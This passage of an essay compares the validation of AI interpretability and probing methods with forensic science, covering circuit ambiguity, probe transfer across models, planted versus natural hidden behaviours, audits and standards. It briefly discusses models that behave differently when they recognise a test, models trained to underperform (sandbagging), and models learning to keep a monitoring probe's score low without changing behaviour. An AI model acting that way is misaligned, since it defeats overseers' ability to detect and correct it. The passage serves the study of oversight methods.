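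The network was small enough for the team to try every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each could be read as a series of logical steps in an average of 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. Most were incompatible with one another. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found this way rose from 38 to 910,000. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) concludes that the more candidate explanations there are, the more likely it is that a spurious one fits the data.

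The problem also occurs in language models, although they are very different from these toy networks and Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when one network had to learn several tasks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

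The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document "the general logic of the AI system". In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same account. Mahale used GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale varied seven settings, using only values from published code, and wrote a program that turned each resulting circuit into a standard statement about where in the model the task is performed and how many components are involved.

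Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. The rate of disagreement is the chance that two of these, picked at random, differ:

disagreement ≈ 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₉²)

Each p is the share of analyses that gave one of the nine statements. The disagreement was 73.2 percent. The most common statement was that the early layers were responsible (41 percent of analyses), and the next was that the late layers were (28 percent). Fixing the most influential setting reduced the disagreement only to 59.4 percent.

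Such figures are less alarming if analysts who name different parts are describing the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that circuits with different parts can do the same job interchangeably. Mahale tested for this and found that the circuits agreed in function hardly more than chance would predict. Both findings could be right, since the first study varied the input texts and Mahale varied the analyst's choices. Mahale's study covers only one small model and one task, and one of its four scoring measures supplied about half of the surviving results. Circuits of equal size were also more consistent than random ones, so they do carry some information.

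DNA analysts face a similar ambiguity, because many combinations of profiles can produce the same mixture. Their software weighs these combinations, and researchers can test its answers on mixtures they made from known people's DNA. But nobody can check which of the 45,543 explanations of the model is true, and there may be no fact that would settle it.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, even if others would work equally well. This is right for detection, because a probe's error rate does not depend on there being a single mechanism. The reply is less convincing when a developer explains a model's behavior, because a different explanation might call for a different remedy.

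### Error rates that may not carry over

People keep the same fingerprint ridges for life, so a 2011 study of fingerprint examiners is still relevant to a case in 2026. A new AI model has new weights, so a method that worked on the last one may fail. For example, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained four kinds of probe on activations at an added true-or-false token, then tested them at the end of the text without that token. On one of Google's Gemma models, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. Only two of the four beat guessing on a Llama model, with scores of about 0.56, and none did on a Qwen model.

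Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, try to make probes portable by replacing raw activations with distances. They run a few hundred reference texts through each model and measure the angle between the activations for a new text and those for each reference text. These distances are often comparable between models even though the raw activations are not directly comparable, so a probe trained on one model's distances can work on another's. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their performance above chance.

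Results varied widely around the average. When the probes predicted the right answer to science questions, AUROC fell only from 99.4 to 99.2 percent. On questions designed to attract popular misconceptions, it fell from 89.1 to 72.5 percent. Guessing scores 50 percent, so on these questions the probes kept only 58 percent of their advantage over guessing (22.5 of 39.1 points).

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested which probes transfer between models. They used 600 unlabelled sentences to rotate one model's activations into line with another's. Probes for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, kept at least 94 percent of their advantage over guessing. Probes that predicted whether the model would change its answer to please the user did worse, partly because different models give in on different prompts. One type fell from 0.82 to 0.62,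 and a simpler type from 0.78 to 0.71. Safety assessments mostly depend on claims about what the model will do, and these transferred less well.

Alarm thresholds also need to be checked on new data. Alpman and Altun set one to flag 5 percent of harmless prompts in one collection, and it flagged a larger share in another. They also advise developers who still have the original labelled texts to train a new probe, which takes few resources. Forensic error rates do not transfer perfectly either, as Houston's cautious firearms examiners show. But a developer can remeasure its error rate for each release far more easily than the FBI could repeat its firearms study, so it needs the old rate only as a first estimate.

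### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Forensic test makers can use real samples, such as a volunteer's fingerprint or a tube of blood with a certified alcohol content. A model trained to have a secret habit is only a stand-in for one that developed a dangerous habit without anyone intending it.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a habit in a model matters. They trained small models to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the versions showed a habit about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might have done better on one version simply because its habit was stronger.

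The success of four interpretability tools varied widely with the training method, the data and the base model. No training method was consistently the easiest to detect, and the ranking of methods often changed from one habit to another. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the results.

The team also trained fresh models to imitate the responses of the altered ones. Activation oracles led an investigator to the habit 41.1 percent of the time in the original models but only 16.3 percent in their imitators. This may be because the original models were trained on unnatural text, which left traces that the tools could detect, while the imitators were trained only on ordinary-looking answers. The tools also did better when they could compare a model with a version that lacked the habit, which auditors of frontier models often don't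 have.

Sheshadri and colleagues saw the same effect in larger models. Their agent found the hidden behaviour in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group and 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest, averaged across tools. The groups had the same hidden behaviours and differed only in their training. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

Natural behaviours may be harder still. Karvonen and colleagues found that their three tools did not help an agent predict natural behaviour, although the same kinds of tools had helped in auditing games. They suggest that a planted secret often appears in the activations as a concept with no source in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt, where it does not stand out.

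The error could also go the other way. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, and they think this may have made them harder to detect than models that learn to underperform by accident. Szablewski's models had only about a billion parameters and their behaviours were trivial, so the size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. It would be reasonable to plant each behaviour in several ways and publish the tool's result for each, because a tool that succeeds on only one training method may be detecting the method rather than the behaviour.

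### Models that recognize tests and change with training

A forensic examiner may recognize a test, as Houston's analysts sometimes did, but this doesn't change the fingerprint. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, even a perfect probe can show only how the model behaves when tested. Developers can reduce this problem by also running their tools on transcripts from ordinary use, although the situations they fear most may never occur in those transcripts.

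Training can also move the information that a probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after the later stages of training, using questions about the authorship of texts. Probes that read the tokens of the text transferred between the two versions with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes worked less well after training in four of six model families on at least one collection of texts. A probe placed there could therefore miss something that the model still represents elsewhere.

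The problem is more serious if the developer uses the probe's score as a training signal, because the model might learn to keep the score low without changing its behaviour. Criminals also evade forensic tests, for example by wearing gloves or selling a new drug that the standard test does not cover, but wearing gloves does not invalidate earlier fingerprint studies. A developer could keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking. Outsiders would be more likely to believe that those probes had been kept out of training if someone else held them.

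### Access to the weights

NIST sent one DNA mixture to 108 laboratories and found that most of them got it wrong. No such comparison is possible for a closed model, because only the developer and the people the developer chooses can read its activations. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. But Anthropic decided who received access, and other researchers could not check the results.

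Interpretability research as a whole is more open than this suggests. Lan and colleagues note that much of its progress has come from public online communities, and that the work needs fewer resources than many other fields. Szablewski and colleagues released their models, data and code, so anyone can check their work. Outsiders can therefore discover that a method is weak, but not whether it went wrong on a particular closed model. The stakes are also more concentrated, because a wrong conclusion about a widely used model affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a bad forensic laboratory in one city affects that city's cases.

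### The missing opponent

In an American trial, the other side can question a forensic examiner, hire its own expert and ask the judge to exclude the evidence. It has a reason to do so, and such challenges have led judges to exclude DNA software results outside a laboratory's validated range. A system card faces no comparable challenge, and no judge can exclude the evidence in it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the tests, judged that catastrophic risks remained low, and decided who could use the model. It chose a more restricted release than its own policy required, so the process does not always favour the company's sales.

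Courts are a limited safeguard against faulty forensic methods. They admitted hair and bite-mark comparisons for decades, because the opposing side can expose a fault only if it has enough money, expertise and data to find it.

A developer could create an opponent on a small scale by having one team argue, from the same data used in a safety assessment, that the model is unsafe. An outside referee could then publish a decision. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, a referee scored how clear the evidence was, and the auditors needed at least 4 out of 7 for every accusation. European law may also bring in real opponents, since the AI Act gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". Mahale's results suggest that such a person's expert might attack an explanation based on circuits by changing one defensible setting and getting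 a different explanation.

### Where interpretability has the advantage

Interpretability researchers can repeat a measurement almost exactly, which human examiners cannot do. If two runs of a probe differ by more than rounding error, something in the setup has changed, and an engineer can look for it.

Interpretability tests also leave their samples intact. A DNA analyst may use up a small stain and leave nothing for the defence to examine, but anyone with permission can copy a transcript and its activations, so a second team can study exactly the same material, even years later.

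Large experiments are also much easier to run on models than on forensic evidence. The FBI needed 173 volunteers to make 8,640 firearms comparisons. Mahale set the pass marks for a study on 6 August 2026 and had a paper on 15,840 combinations of settings by 12 August. The model in that study was very small, but studies of larger models can also be cheap. Karvonen and colleagues found that a less expensive model could run successful investigations for under a tenth of the cost of their usual investigator.

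Blind tests are easier to automate for model audits than for forensic casework. Human auditors cannot audit a model again once they learn what was planted in it, whereas an AI agent can start every audit with no memory of the last. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 11,648 audits this way, while Houston's laboratory took over three years to complete 901 blind cases. But the agent's results may not apply to human auditors, and repeating audits does not add new behaviours to the test.

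These advantages make it much easier to check whether a tool is consistent and to count its errors once the right answers are known. They do not help determine the right answer in a case of suspected deception.

### Whether it is too early for standards

Some researchers worry that standards written now would freeze immature methods. Lan and colleagues also want to avoid "locking in assumptions too early in the field's development", and they think a new field benefits from starting out free-form. But they think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to begin writing guidelines, provided that people can revise them.

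The argument for waiting is that standards are hard to change once published and that a committee cannot yet tell which choices matter. The fiber-training standard, which took nearly five years, supports the first point, and Mahale's study supports the second. In that study, the settings for disabling parts of the model explained most of the variation in circuit size, so a committee might reasonably have standardized those settings. Doing so would have reduced disagreement between the final statements only from 73.2 to 70.1 percent. The choice of scoring measure affected disagreement far more, although it had almost no effect on circuit size.

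The case for waiting also depends on unvalidated tools doing little harm in the meantime. This is its weakest part, because developers already cite evidence from model internals when they assess their models.

People who want interpretability standards now can point to what forensic science did without standards. By the time the FBI used DNA to check hair comparisons, courts had precedents for admitting them and examiners had built careers on them. Applying this history to AI assumes that decisions about models will come to depend on interpretability as some verdicts depended on hair comparisons. So far, interpretability has been one kind of evidence among several. It also assumes that an early standard would expose weak methods, but the bloodstain standards may have made them look respectable instead.

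The argument for waiting is strong when a standard would require developers to use a particular tool, but weak when it would set a performance requirement they could meet with any tool.

Mahale proposes a rule under which an analyst runs the study with every defensible combination of settings and may file the most common statement only if its share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. If α is 0.2, the statement needs a share of at least 80 percent. The most common statement for GPT-2 small had 41 percent. A tool that is consistently wrong would pass, so the analyst would still need a validation study. Someone independent would also have to decide which settings are defensible, because a developer could reach 80 percent by leaving out settings that produce other statements.
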